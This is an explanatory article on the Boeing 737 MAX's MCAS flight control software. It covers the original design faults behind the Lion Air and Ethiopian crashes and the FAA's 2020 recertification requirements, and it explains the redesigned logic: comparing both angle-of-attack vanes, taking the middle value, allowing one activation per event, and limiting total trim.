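# The MCAS redesign and the 2020 recertification of the Boeing 737 MAX

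## MCAS as first certified and the faults that grounded the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a twin-engined airliner that dates from 1967. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version, the MAX 8, in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a MAX 8 flying as Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another MAX 8, crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The FAA grounded the type three days later and lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after Boeing rewrote part of the flight control software.

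The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On both accident flights, it acted on a false reading from one sensor, and it acted again after the pilots had corrected it. The new version compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and stops while the pilots can still hold the nose up with the control column alone.

### Angle of attack, stabilizer, elevator and trim

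The angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with AOA up to a critical angle, beyond which the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift falls and the wing stalls. The 737 MAX measures AOA with two vanes, one on each side of the fuselage, that turn with the airflow. When the reading nears the stalling angle, a device called the stick shaker rattles the pilot's control column as a warning.

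Two surfaces at the tail control pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. The larger one, the horizontal stabilizer, sets the aeroplane's balance. The elevator, a smaller flap hinged to the stabilizer's rear edge, moves with the control column. When the pilot pulls back, the elevator swings up, the tail drops and the nose rises. Pilots trim the aeroplane so that they don't have to hold a heavy column for the whole flight. They use thumb switches on the control wheel to run an electric motor, which tilts the entire stabilizer until the aeroplane keeps its attitude with no force on the column. Two cutout switches on the centre stand disconnect the motor. The pilots must then move the stabilizer by hand with a trim wheel, which gets harder to turn as speed increases and as the aeroplane gets further out of trim.

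The elevator is weaker than the stabilizer. Tilting the stabilizer changes the angle at which the whole tail meets the air, while moving the elevator changes only the shape of the rear part, so it takes more than one degree of elevator to cancel one degree of stabilizer. The elevator can also move only so far, so if the stabilizer tilts far enough in the nose-down direction, the nose will drop even with the column all the way back. The pull may become exhausting well before the stabilizer reaches that point.

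A system's authority is the largest effect its commands can have on the aeroplane. Counterforce is the effect a human can exert directly against the system's output without first switching it off. Pilots could counter MCAS with the column, which moves the elevator, and the thumb switches, which drive the stabilizer back.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (AOA), the engines and their housings pitch the nose up, so the pilot feels the column grow lighter over the last few degrees before the stall, where the certification rules require a firm pull. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2020) lists five sections of the US airworthiness code that require more column force there than the MAX would have had without MCAS (14 CFR 25.143, 25.201, 25.203, 25.251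 and 25.255).

An airliner seldom goes near this part of its range. Fehrm (2020), in *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, an analysis for the trade outlet Leeham News, calls the aeroplane perfectly flyable there for a pilot who knows about the quirk. MCAS was meant to satisfy a rule about how the controls feel to the pilot. Boeing had studied several remedies and also made some aerodynamic changes, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

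Boeing built MCAS into the Speed Trim System, which the 737 NG already had. When a pilot flying by hand drifts from the trimmed speed, Speed Trim moves the stabilizer so that the force on the column resists the change, as another rule requires. MCAS similarly responded to AOA. When the angle rose past a threshold, it trimmed the nose down, and the pilot had to pull harder to keep turning or climbing.

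The most critical account of this choice is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The reviewers found that MCAS used the stabilizer to change the feel of the column rather than to trim, a purpose the regulations had never considered. The team believed that if the FAA's engineers had understood this, they would probably have required a special analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a military tanker version of the Boeing 767 already had one. The reviewers also could not rule out that MCAS worked as a protection against stalling, which would have made its vulnerability to a single failure unacceptable under FAA guidance.

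Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 the company decided to extend it to low speeds, because the aeroplane's behaviour near the stall was unacceptable with Speed Trim alone. Control surfaces are less effective at low speed, so MCAS had to move the stabilizer further to produce the same feel, and its largest commands were therefore at low speed.

### The original logic

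MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. One of the two flight control computers (FCCs) read the AOA from a single vane and compared it with a threshold that varied with Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. When the AOA exceeded the threshold, the computer moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. The size of the movement depended on speed and AOA. The maximum, at low speed, was 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds. When the AOA fell back below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its earlier position.

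The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the thumb switches. But releasing the switch also reset MCAS, and if the AOA reading was still high five seconds later, the computer issued another nose-down command. A vane stuck at a high reading could therefore trigger a new command after every correction. Fehrm explains that the reset came from Speed Trim, where it makes sense because a pilot who trims has chosen a new balance, and Speed Trim should start again from there. The need for MCAS depends only on the AOA, so trimming should not have reset it.

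Each command also moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position. If MCAS moved it 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot reversed only 2 degrees, the stabilizer would be 2.5 degrees nose-down of its starting point after five rounds, and the sixth command would take it to 5 degrees. The software limited the size of each command but not their total, and it did not compare sensors. The Joint Authorities Technical Review listed both omissions as failures to contain the effects of a fault.

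Fehrm thinks the reset was the only thing that needed fixing. With the correct criterion, a false reading would have produced one nose-down movement, which a pilot could have held with the column and then trimmed out. This explains the two crashes persuasively, since MCAS acted repeatedly on both flights. But with only the reset fixed, a single damaged vane could still have pushed the nose down soon after take-off. The crew would then have had to respond correctly, as Boeing's safety case had relied on them to do, while dealing with other warnings.

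### The hazard class and the expected pilot

Before certification, a manufacturer lists how each system can fail and grades each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design needs. Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres airliners ordinarily use. Boeing defined a major failure as a remote event that could reduce control capability or add to the crew's workload.

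The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found an MCAS failure condition classified as hazardous, for which the required probability was one in ten million. Boeing reached that figure partly by counting a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aeroplane would be in the relevant part of the flight envelope, so the system itself had to meet only one in ten thousand. The reviewers objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from flight-test guidance, where it is used to help choose test cases.

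The rating of major depended on how pilots would respond. The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used for flight controls on all its models. Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognize an uncommanded input and counter it with normal control movements and no special procedure, that this would take no exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately trim away any heavy column force, and that they would follow the memorized emergency steps. Boeing concluded that a crew could return to level flight with either the column or the trim switches, and would treat continued movement as a runaway stabilizer, meaning stabilizer movement that nobody has commanded. The assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, so the weakness was not limited to Boeing.

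Boeing's analysis allowed pilots four seconds to respond, one to recognize the fault and three to react. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabilizer would move a little over one degree in that time, which should have been easy to overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study behind the FAA's figures. The three-second allowance dated back at least to 1968 guidance, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and a later NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected. Test pilots know which fault is coming and what to do about it, but a crew on a scheduled flight gets no such notice.

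Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabilizer at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column get heavier. The test left out the other effects of a false AOA reading, which in the real aeroplane also sets off the stick shaker and warnings that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagree. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once.

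Boeing assumed that the crew would fully retrim the aeroplane after each false activation, so it judged several activations to be no worse than one. The safety analysis also fell behind the design. According to the NTSB, pilots in a motion simulator reassessed the hazard after the March 2016 change and kept the same severity rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C of its requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aeroplane with Revision E. Boeing saw no reason to revise the analysis because it regarded high speed as the critical case.

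The FAA was poorly placed to notice the faults in MCAS. It at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing employees authorized to approve work on its behalf. The reviewers judged that FAA engineers could not have learned from the papers they did receive which signals MCAS used or how far its authority went. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft flight crew operating manual during certification, and the FAA board that decides on pilot training never fully understood the function.

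### The two accidents

On Lion Air Flight 610, the left angle-of-attack vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout. Indonesian investigators later established that an earlier repair had left this replacement sensor miscalibrated. The captain's stick shaker activated as the nose lifted for take-off, and the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, the stabilizer trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed back, but about five seconds after they finished, the stabilizer trimmed nose-down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended. After they retracted the flaps, automatic nose-down commands came more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command with the thumb switches, but only partly countered the last few, and the aeroplane crashed into the sea.

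A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aeroplane on its previous flight. After several rounds, the captain noticed the automatic trimming and used the cutout switches to stop it. When he turned the switches back on, the problem returned at once, so he flew to the destination on manual trim. The FAA took this as evidence that an average crew with no prior awareness could handle the failure with existing procedures. One crew's success was weak support for that conclusion, since the next crew had lost the aeroplane. On 7 November 2018 the agency issued an emergency airworthiness directive (AD), a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. It described the symptoms of a false AOA reading and told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

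Four months later, just after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 lifted off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right, and the captain's stick shaker started. Once the flaps were up, an automatic command moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds. Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond in four seconds, but the captain began to trim back about twelve seconds after the movement began, and he recovered only part of it. A second command followed about five seconds after he finished. He countered it fully, but the aeroplane was still out of trim from the first. The crew then used the cutout switches, as the directive instructed. This stopped MCAS but also disabled electric trim, so they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs, consistent with the cutout switches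 being back on. Five seconds after those inputs, another automatic nose-down command followed, and the nose began to fall.

### The FAA's seven safety issues

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after satellite tracking data and wreckage from Ethiopia had pointed to a common cause. It then reviewed the accident data and the MCAS design and identified seven issues for Boeing to address before the MAX could fly again. Some went beyond the causes of the two crashes. The AOA DISAGREE message, which tells pilots that the two vanes' readings differ, was meant to be standard but worked only for airlines that had chosen an optional AOA indicator. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report by experts with no part in the original certification, also notes this. Boeing and the FAA found the computer failure in the sixth row when they reviewed the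 safety analysis as a whole.

Under the fourth and sixth requirements, safety after a stabilizer failure can no longer depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure, as it did in the reasoning behind the original hazard grade.

| | Safety issue | What the FAA required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False data from a single AOA sensor activated MCAS. | One failed sensor must not activate MCAS or prevent continued safe flight and landing. |
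| 2 | While the AOA reading stayed high, each release of the pilot's trim switch reset MCAS and led to a new command. | An activation must produce a single nose-down command. |
| 3 | Each command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount whatever its position, and several together exceeded what the elevator could counter. | After a false activation, the crew must still be able to control the aeroplane with basic piloting techniques. |
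| 4 | The crews could not effectively manage the stabilizer movement together with the other effects of the sensor failure. | After any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how promptly the crew performs an emergency procedure. |
| 5 | The AOA DISAGREE message worked only on aeroplanes with the optional AOA indicator. | The display software must alert the crew whenever the left and right sensors disagree. |
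| 6 | An extremely remote failure in an FCC could move the stabilizer and needed timely action by the pilots. | Continued safe flight and landing must not depend on how promptly the crew performs an emergency procedure. |
| 7 | The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aeroplane was out of calibration, and nobody detected it. | Repair instructions for the sensor must ensure correct calibration. |

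## Comparing both angle-of-attack sensors

In the new software, each flight control computer (FCC) reads both angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes instead of one and disables MCAS if the readings differ by too much. Otherwise, it uses the middle of three values, the two current readings and the value it last selected, so that one slightly faulty vane cannot trigger MCAS.

### From the vanes to the computers

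The left and right vanes each feed a separate air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which converts the sensor's electrical signal into data for other systems. Each ADIRU sends its AOA value directly to both FCCs, so neither FCC relies on the other for a vane's reading.

The ADIRU also marks each value as valid unless it detects a fault in the sensor's electrical circuit, such as a break or a short. It cannot detect a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor, because the circuit still carries a normal signal, but for the wrong angle. The FAA calls such a reading "valid erroneous" data. Both accidents involved data of this kind, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order that made the new software compulsory.

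The software handles a detected sensor failure and a false reading marked valid in opposite ways. After a detected failure, the bad sensor's reading is no longer marked valid, so the software can identify that sensor and keep running MCAS and Speed Trim on the good one. It then has no second reading to compare, and the checks described below do not run. The crew learns of the failure from the SPEED TRIM FAIL light on the overhead panel when they recall the caution lights during the descent.

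Several commenters, including the Turkish aviation authority and the British Airline Pilots' Association (BALPA), asked the FAA not to leave MCAS available after certain sensor failures, because it would then depend on a single vane for the rest of the flight, as it did on the accident flights. The FAA replied that the remaining vane would also have to fail independently on the same flight, without the electronics detecting it. It classed that combination as extremely improbable, meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the whole life of a fleet. When FAA engineers and pilots tested the combination, MCAS moved the stabilizer once, by 2.5 degrees at most, and the pilots could control the aeroplane with the column, the trim switches or both.

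### The split-vane monitor

When both readings are labeled valid, the computer has to find errors by comparing them. The split-vane monitor does this once the crew has retracted the flaps. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the monitor disables MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight.

The master caution light then comes on, along with a flight control caution and SPEED TRIM FAIL. The pilots can cancel the master caution, but SPEED TRIM FAIL stays lit. They don't have to do anything to make the aeroplane safe. Because they can leave the cutout switches alone, their thumb switches still move the stabilizer. The airline cannot dispatch the aeroplane again until mechanics have repaired the system.

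Boeing set the limit at 5.5 degrees because two healthy vanes do not always agree. The sensors have electrical and mechanical tolerances, and the airflow on the two sides of the nose can differ briefly, such as when the aeroplane slips sideways. The limit had to be wide enough to allow for these differences and narrow enough to exclude a reading that might trigger MCAS falsely. If it were too narrow, MCAS would shut down unnecessarily, and the aeroplane needs MCAS to meet the handling rules. One commenter feared that turbulence would trigger MCAS in cruise and that its shutdown would leave the crew without the autopilot. The FAA answered that turbulence and gusts had not triggered MCAS in flight tests, and that the autopilot remains available after most MCAS failures.

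### The AOA DISAGREE alert

A separate alert, AOA DISAGREE, appears on both pilots' main displays when the vane readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It comes from the display software and has no effect on MCAS. A steady difference of 7 degrees would therefore disable MCAS and light SPEED TRIM FAIL without triggering AOA DISAGREE.

The higher limit makes sense because the revised AOA DISAGREE checklist sends the pilots to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. A badly wrong vane justifies that work because it also corrupts the airspeed and altitude on its side, but a small difference would not.

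The message did not work on many MAXs because Boeing, while developing the display software, mistakenly tied it to the optional AOA indicator, a dial that shows the angle. Nobody identified the mistake until after the MAX had entered service. The FAA's advisory board asked Boeing for a root-cause analysis, which Boeing supplied in November 2019 and the board accepted. The new display software enables the message on every MAX. It also keeps the message visible below 400 feet, where the old software could blank it, so that the crew does not miss it when they are busiest.

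BALPA and others wanted the AOA indicator to become standard too. The FAA declined, because the rules don't require one and pilots' displays already show other signs of an approaching stall.

### Taking the middle value

If the readings are within 5.5 degrees of each other, the computer uses middle-value selection to get one number to compare with the MCAS threshold. At each step, it takes the left reading, the right reading and its own previous output, which starts at zero, and keeps the middle value.

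The output is the middle value of the two sensor readings and the previous output. It therefore changes only when both readings are above it or both are below it, and then it moves to the nearer reading.

Suppose the right vane is correct and the left one reads 5 degrees high, which is too little to trip the monitor. The aeroplane pitches up to an AOA of 14 degrees, then back down. The real computer calculates in much finer steps, but the pattern is the same.

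| Right vane (correct) | Left vane (5 degrees high) | Previous output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| 14 | 19 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

As the angle of attack rises, the output follows the lower vane reading, which is the correct one here. As the angle falls, the output stays at 14 until the higher reading drops below 14, then follows the higher reading.

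The real MCAS threshold varies with speed, but this example assumes that MCAS activates at 12 degrees and resets at 10. MCAS activates when the lower of the two vane readings passes 12, at the same time as the true angle. The false vane passed 12 when the true angle was only 7, and in the original design this would have activated MCAS if the active computer had been reading that vane. However, the output falls to 10 only when the true angle is 5, so MCAS resets late and keeps its nose-down trim for longer than it should.

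If the left vane instead reads 5 degrees low, MCAS activates late, at a true angle of 17 degrees, because the output follows the faulty vane as the angle increases. During the delay, the pilot feels the light column forces that MCAS was meant to correct. MCAS resets at the right time.

The output can rise past any threshold only if both vanes have passed it, because otherwise at least two of the three numbers are still below it, and so is the middle one. By the same reasoning, the output can fall below the reset point only when both vanes have. One vane alone can delay MCAS's activation or reset, but it cannot activate MCAS. A commenter objected that MCAS could still use readings up to 5.5 degrees apart, and the FAA replied that it had tested the system with such offsets and found it compliant and safe.

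### Why the software needs both checks

The split-vane monitor is still needed even though the middle value keeps a single vane from starting MCAS. If a vane sticks at a very high reading, the output follows the good vane up but never comes back down, because the stuck vane is always above it. If the pilot later flies a turn tight enough to take the good vane past the threshold, MCAS activates correctly but cannot reset, so the nose-down trim stays in. A vane that sticks very low keeps the output down, so MCAS is never available when the aeroplane needs it. The monitor prevents both failures by shutting MCAS off when the two vanes' readings differ by a large amount.

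Boeing added the middle value because the monitor can miss a faulty sensor whose reading swings up and down. If the swings are small, or exceed 5.5 degrees only briefly, the monitor may never trip. An oscillating signal is a particular problem for the new MCAS because the software allows one activation for each high-AOA event, and every swing from low to high could count as a new event.

If the right vane is steady at 8 degrees and the left vane swings between 4 and 12, an output that starts at 8 stays at 8. When the left vane reads 4, the middle of 4, 8 and 8 is 8, and when it reads 12, the middle of 8, 8 and 12 is 8. An average of the two vanes would swing between 6 and 10.

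One commenter worried that the method could diverge or cause an oscillation. The selection cannot diverge by itself, because its output always lies between the two current readings. Oscillation of the aeroplane is harder to rule out once MCAS reacts to that output, because each stabilizer movement changes the angle that the vanes measure. The FAA relied on analysis and tests, including tests with a swinging sensor, and found no such oscillation.

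### The sensor errors on the accident flights

Mechanics in Denpasar fitted the miscalibrated Lion Air sensor on 28 October 2018, two days after speed and altitude warnings first appeared on the captain's display, according to Medcom.id, an Indonesian news site reporting the investigators' account. The sensor had been through Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop, in 2017, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (Keneally, 2019) gives the sensor's error as 21 degrees.

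A difference of 21 degrees is almost four times the monitor's limit. With the new software, the monitor would have begun counting when the flaps came up and then disabled MCAS for the rest of the flight. Even before that, the middle value would have protected the aeroplane, because the output would have followed the right-hand vane. The difference was also large and steady enough to trigger AOA DISAGREE on a MAX with a working alert. The captain's stick shaker would still have been active, because it depends on the vane on that side.

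The sensor on the Ethiopian flight failed suddenly. According to BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, both vanes gave normal values during the take-off run and at lift-off. Their readings then differed by 59.2 degrees, more than ten times the limit. Better calibration might have saved the Lion Air flight, but no check on the ground would have found a sensor that was still working at lift-off. Comparing the vanes in flight can detect both kinds of fault.

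### The dispute over the Ethiopian sensor

Investigators agree that the left reading was false and set off MCAS, but they disagree about why it was false. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) completed its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, on 23 December 2022. Its statement of probable cause, which appears in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributes the crash to repeated uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false AOA input. The bureau traced that input to electrical faults in the aeroplane.

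The NTSB disputed this in published comments. It found that the vane had broken off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird. It also said that it had given the Ethiopian bureau evidence of this, which the final report left out. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reported that the French investigators also pointed to a bird. The FAA's description of the sensor fits this account. When a vane breaks off, a counterweight inside the sensor falls and produces a high reading, like the one on the flight recorder.

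None of this rules out MCAS as a cause. In comments quoted by Flightradar24, the French bureau said it agreed with the Ethiopian conclusions about the system's contribution. Its objections were mainly about how the report treated the crew's performance. Javier de Luis, an MIT aerospace professor whose sister died on the flight, told AviationPros he feared the argument would still create doubt about the main cause of the two crashes.

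The new software would have caught the false reading whatever caused it, because the other vane was working. The cause matters more for how likely both vanes are to fail on the same future flight. A bird usually hits one side of the nose, but a manufacturing defect, an electrical supply fault or a mistake at a repair shop that handles many sensors could in principle affect both.

### What two sensors cannot do

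Two differing readings show that something is wrong, but not which vane is at fault. The families of the Ethiopian flight's victims, BALPA and many others asked the FAA for a third source of AOA, either another vane or a value calculated from other data. With three, the computer could discard the odd one out and keep MCAS running on the remaining two.

The FAA replied that MCAS does not need to keep running after a single failure. A system must survive such a failure only if the aeroplane cannot fly and land safely without it, and the agency had found in simulator and flight tests that the MAX can. Without MCAS, the pilot can still push the column forward to bring the nose down. The FAA says the aeroplane still needs MCAS because the rules are stricter for an aeroplane in full working order than for one with a fault. A twin-engined airliner, for example, must meet every rule with both engines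 running, but after losing one it only has to continue safely and land.

The argument is sound within its scope, but it depends entirely on the finding that the aeroplane is safe without MCAS. It also does not cover two vanes that are wrong in the same way. If both read 8 degrees high, their difference is zero, so the monitor does not trip, and the middle value is also 8 degrees high. MCAS would then activate at an angle where the aeroplane does not need it. Sensors on Airbus aircraft have given matching false readings in service.

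When the families asked whether the two sensors were truly redundant, the FAA answered that they were, because the failure of one does not impede the other. That is true of damage to a single vane, but one cause could still affect both sensors. The agency addressed the most obvious shared cause, poor calibration, through maintenance. Collins Aerospace, which publishes the sensor's repair manual, added a final independent check for errors introduced during a repair. Before each grounded MAX could return to service, its operator had to hold both vanes at known positions with a special fixture and confirm that the readings were accurate.

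The final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), includes an installation test on a sensor with a known error. The FAA concluded from the investigation that the existing procedure does identify a miscalibrated sensor. The test helps only if mechanics carry it out properly, and the investigators could not establish that those in Denpasar had done so.

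If birds break both vanes in flight, one after the other, the first break makes the readings differ and the monitor disables MCAS before the second. Damage would get past the comparison only if both vanes failed at almost the same moment and moved to similar high values. The FAA considered this even less likely than two separate failures on one flight, but it did not rely on the comparison alone. In its tests, the aeroplane remained controllable after such a failure because MCAS activated only once and the pilots could hold the nose up using only the column.

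## One activation per event and a limit on total trim

Comparing the vanes cannot rule out every false activation, so Boeing also limited what MCAS can do once it has started. The new software allows one activation each time the angle of attack (AOA) rises past the threshold. A separate check, the maximum command limit, shuts MCAS off if the stabilizer has moved too far in total. Boeing worked first on the rules for activation and reset. As the FAA reviewed and tested Boeing's proposals, it looked more broadly at how MCAS works within the Speed Trim System.

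### What starts an activation

The original MCAS could activate on any AOA reading above the threshold. The new software activates MCAS only when the reading rises from below the threshold to above it with the flaps already up and the autopilot off. Boeing kept the same thresholds. The FAA told commenters that they are lower than the AOA at which the stick shaker starts, so MCAS acts before the stall warning does.

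This rule alone would probably have kept MCAS from activating on the two accident flights, even without a comparison of the sensors. On both flights the false reading was already above the threshold when the crew retracted the flaps, so the software would not have detected a crossing.

The rule gives less protection if a vane breaks later in the climb, with the flaps up and a pilot flying by hand. The reading then jumps from low to high, which the computer cannot distinguish from a real approach to a stall. MCAS will activate once unless something else stops it.

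The FAA says MCAS becomes available again when the reading falls "sufficiently" below the threshold, but does not say how far that is. Without a gap, a reading that hovered around the threshold could activate MCAS repeatedly. The pilot's trim switch no longer resets MCAS, so Boeing also removed the five-second wait that used to follow the switch's release.

### One allowance for each event

During each high-AOA event, MCAS's nose-down commands cannot total more than one full command, whatever the pilots do with the trim switches. A full command is 2.5 degrees at low speed and less at higher speeds.

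When a pilot presses a thumb switch, MCAS stops and the pilot's command moves the stabilizer. When the pilot lets go, MCAS may continue, but only with what is left of the allowance. According to the FAA's overview, MCAS resumes after the pilot releases the switch, but the FAA's detailed description also requires the AOA to still be high and increasing. The reading from a vane stuck at one false value does not increase, so under the detailed description, a pilot who trims early in the activation would end it.

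Suppose a pilot pulls into a tight turn at low speed and the AOA passes the threshold. MCAS moves the stabilizer 1 degree nose-down. The column feels heavy, so the pilot trims 0.4 degrees nose-up, releases the switch, and keeps pulling. MCAS then uses its remaining 1.5 degrees, which leaves the stabilizer 2.1 degrees nose-down of its starting position. The original software would have started a new command of 2.5 degrees.

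After the turn, MCAS has to reverse its own trim. If the pilot has not used the trim switches, MCAS returns the stabilizer to where it was before the activation. If the pilot has used them, MCAS reverses only the nose-down movement it commanded after the pilot's last input. In the example, it reverses 1.5 degrees, which returns the stabilizer to where the pilot left it, 0.6 degrees nose-down of its starting point.

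Boeing also had to account for pilots who push the column forward as they recover. Switches at the base of the column stop electric trim when the column moves the opposite way, so a push interrupts MCAS's nose-up command. The new software finishes the movement after the interruption. Otherwise, the stabilizer could remain slightly nose-down of its proper position after the manoeuvre.

The return rule keeps the pilot's setting even when that setting is poor. If MCAS falsely moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and stops, and the pilot then trims back only 0.5 degrees, MCAS has nothing to reverse because it has commanded nothing since the pilot's last input. The remaining 2 degrees stay in until the pilot trims them out. Removing them automatically would require the software to override the pilot's trim input based on its own calculation of the right position. The decision to avoid this is easy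 to understand after two crashes in which the computer kept undoing the crew's corrections.

### The same pilot with the old and new software

The timeline below is illustrative and does not reconstruct either accident. The aeroplane is slow enough for MCAS to command its full 2.5 degrees. With the flaps up, a false AOA reading jumps above the threshold and stays constant. For the new software, the timeline also assumes that the other vane has already had a detected electrical failure, so the computers cannot compare the two readings. MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second. After each activation the pilot trims back 0.5 degrees, which takes an assumed two seconds. Positions are in degrees nose-down from the starting point, and times are rounded.

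| Seconds | Original software | Position | New software | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS starts its first command | 0 | MCAS starts its only command | 0 |
| 9 | The command ends | 2.5 | The command ends | 2.5 |
| 11 | The pilot has trimmed back 0.5 | 2.0 | The pilot has trimmed back 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 16 | MCAS starts again after five seconds | 2.0 | No command | 2.0 |
| 26 | The second command ends | 4.5 | No command | 2.0 |
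| 28 | The pilot has trimmed back 0.5 | 4.0 | No command | 2.0 |
| 33 | MCAS starts a third time | 4.0 | No command | 2.0 |
| 42 | The third command ends | 6.5 | No command | 2.0 |
| 44 | The pilot has trimmed back 0.5 | 6.0 | No command | 2.0 |

The original software adds a net 2 degrees of nose-down trim in each cycle of about 16 seconds, until the pilot responds differently or the stabilizer reaches the end of its travel. The new software stops after one command, so a pilot who keeps trimming in small steps brings the airplane closer to being in trim with each step.

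A crew that fully countered each command from the original software could keep flying for a while, as the Lion Air crew did until the last few commands. The FAA concluded that repeated nose-down commands from a single false reading were by far the largest source of workload for the crews. They were also the only flight deck effect that prevented continued safe flight and landing. The agency's simulator tests showed that a trained crew could manage the other effects of a bad sensor, including a false stick shaker.

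### The maximum command limit

The single-activation rule limits a constant false reading to one command, but a reading that falls below the reset point and rises again counts as a new event with a new allowance. The same inattentive pilot would then be in the situation shown in the left half of the table. The first event leaves the stabilizer 2 degrees nose-down. When the reading drops, MCAS does not reverse its command because the pilot was the last to trim, and the second event adds another 2.5 degrees.

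The maximum command limit closes this gap. When MCAS first activates, the flight control computer (FCC) stores the stabilizer's position and from then on compares the current position with it. If the difference reaches a set value, the software automatically disables MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight, as the split-vane monitor does.

If the limit were 3 degrees, a figure chosen only for this example, the second command would stop after 1 degree, which takes less than four seconds. The stabilizer would then stay at 3 degrees nose-down. The FAA does not describe the software moving it back, so the crew would hold the nose up with the column and trim with the thumb switches, which still work.

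Because the comparison uses the stabilizer's actual position, it includes movement that MCAS did not command. A pilot's nose-up trim reduces the difference, and nose-down trim increases it. This makes sense because the elevator has to balance the stabilizer regardless of what moved it.

The computer resets the reference after one continuous minute with the autopilot engaged, or after five continuous minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold. An airliner's proper trim position changes with speed and loading, so a reference set in the climb would be of little use an hour later. The autopilot moves the stabilizer to take load off the column, so a minute of it should leave the aeroplane close to trim. Five minutes of manual flight should do the same, since few pilots would hold a heavy column that long without trimming.

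That last assumption, like Boeing's original ones, is about pilot behaviour. If a crew flew by hand for five minutes without removing the leftover trim, the next activation would start a new count from an already nose-down position. But the crew now has five minutes to make a routine trim correction, whereas the original safety analysis allowed four seconds.

The FAA describes the limit as an additional level of safety and does not expect it to come into use. It would matter only if the other changes failed or were not enough. Middle-value selection already stops one oscillating sensor from producing a series of events, and MCAS normally removes its own trim after each real event. A crew that met several real high-AOA events in quick succession, and trimmed during them, might still get near the limit.

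### What the control column can hold

The FAA gives the purpose of the limit in words. The stabilizer must stop at a point that leaves enough elevator movement for the pilots to control the aeroplane's pitch. The same condition can be written as a balance of pitching moments, the turning effects that push the nose up or down:

*a* × *s* + *m* ≤ *b* × (*E* − *e*)

On the left, *s* is the number of degrees the stabilizer has moved nose-down, *a* is the nose-down moment from each degree, and *m* is a reserve for manoeuvres beyond level flight, such as climbing to clear a hill. On the right, *E* is the elevator's full nose-up travel, *e* is the part already in use before MCAS acted, and *b* is the nose-up moment from each degree of elevator. If the left side is larger, the pilot cannot hold level flight and keep that reserve.

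In an invented example, 2 degrees of elevator cancel 1 degree of stabilizer, the elevator has 16 degrees of travel, and 4 of those must be kept in reserve. An aeroplane in perfect trim then has 12 degrees of elevator available, enough to balance 6 degrees of stabilizer. The original software would pass that limit during the third command in the table. If the pilot was already using 6 degrees of elevator when MCAS first acted, only 6 would still be available, and the stabilizer limit would fall to 3 degrees.

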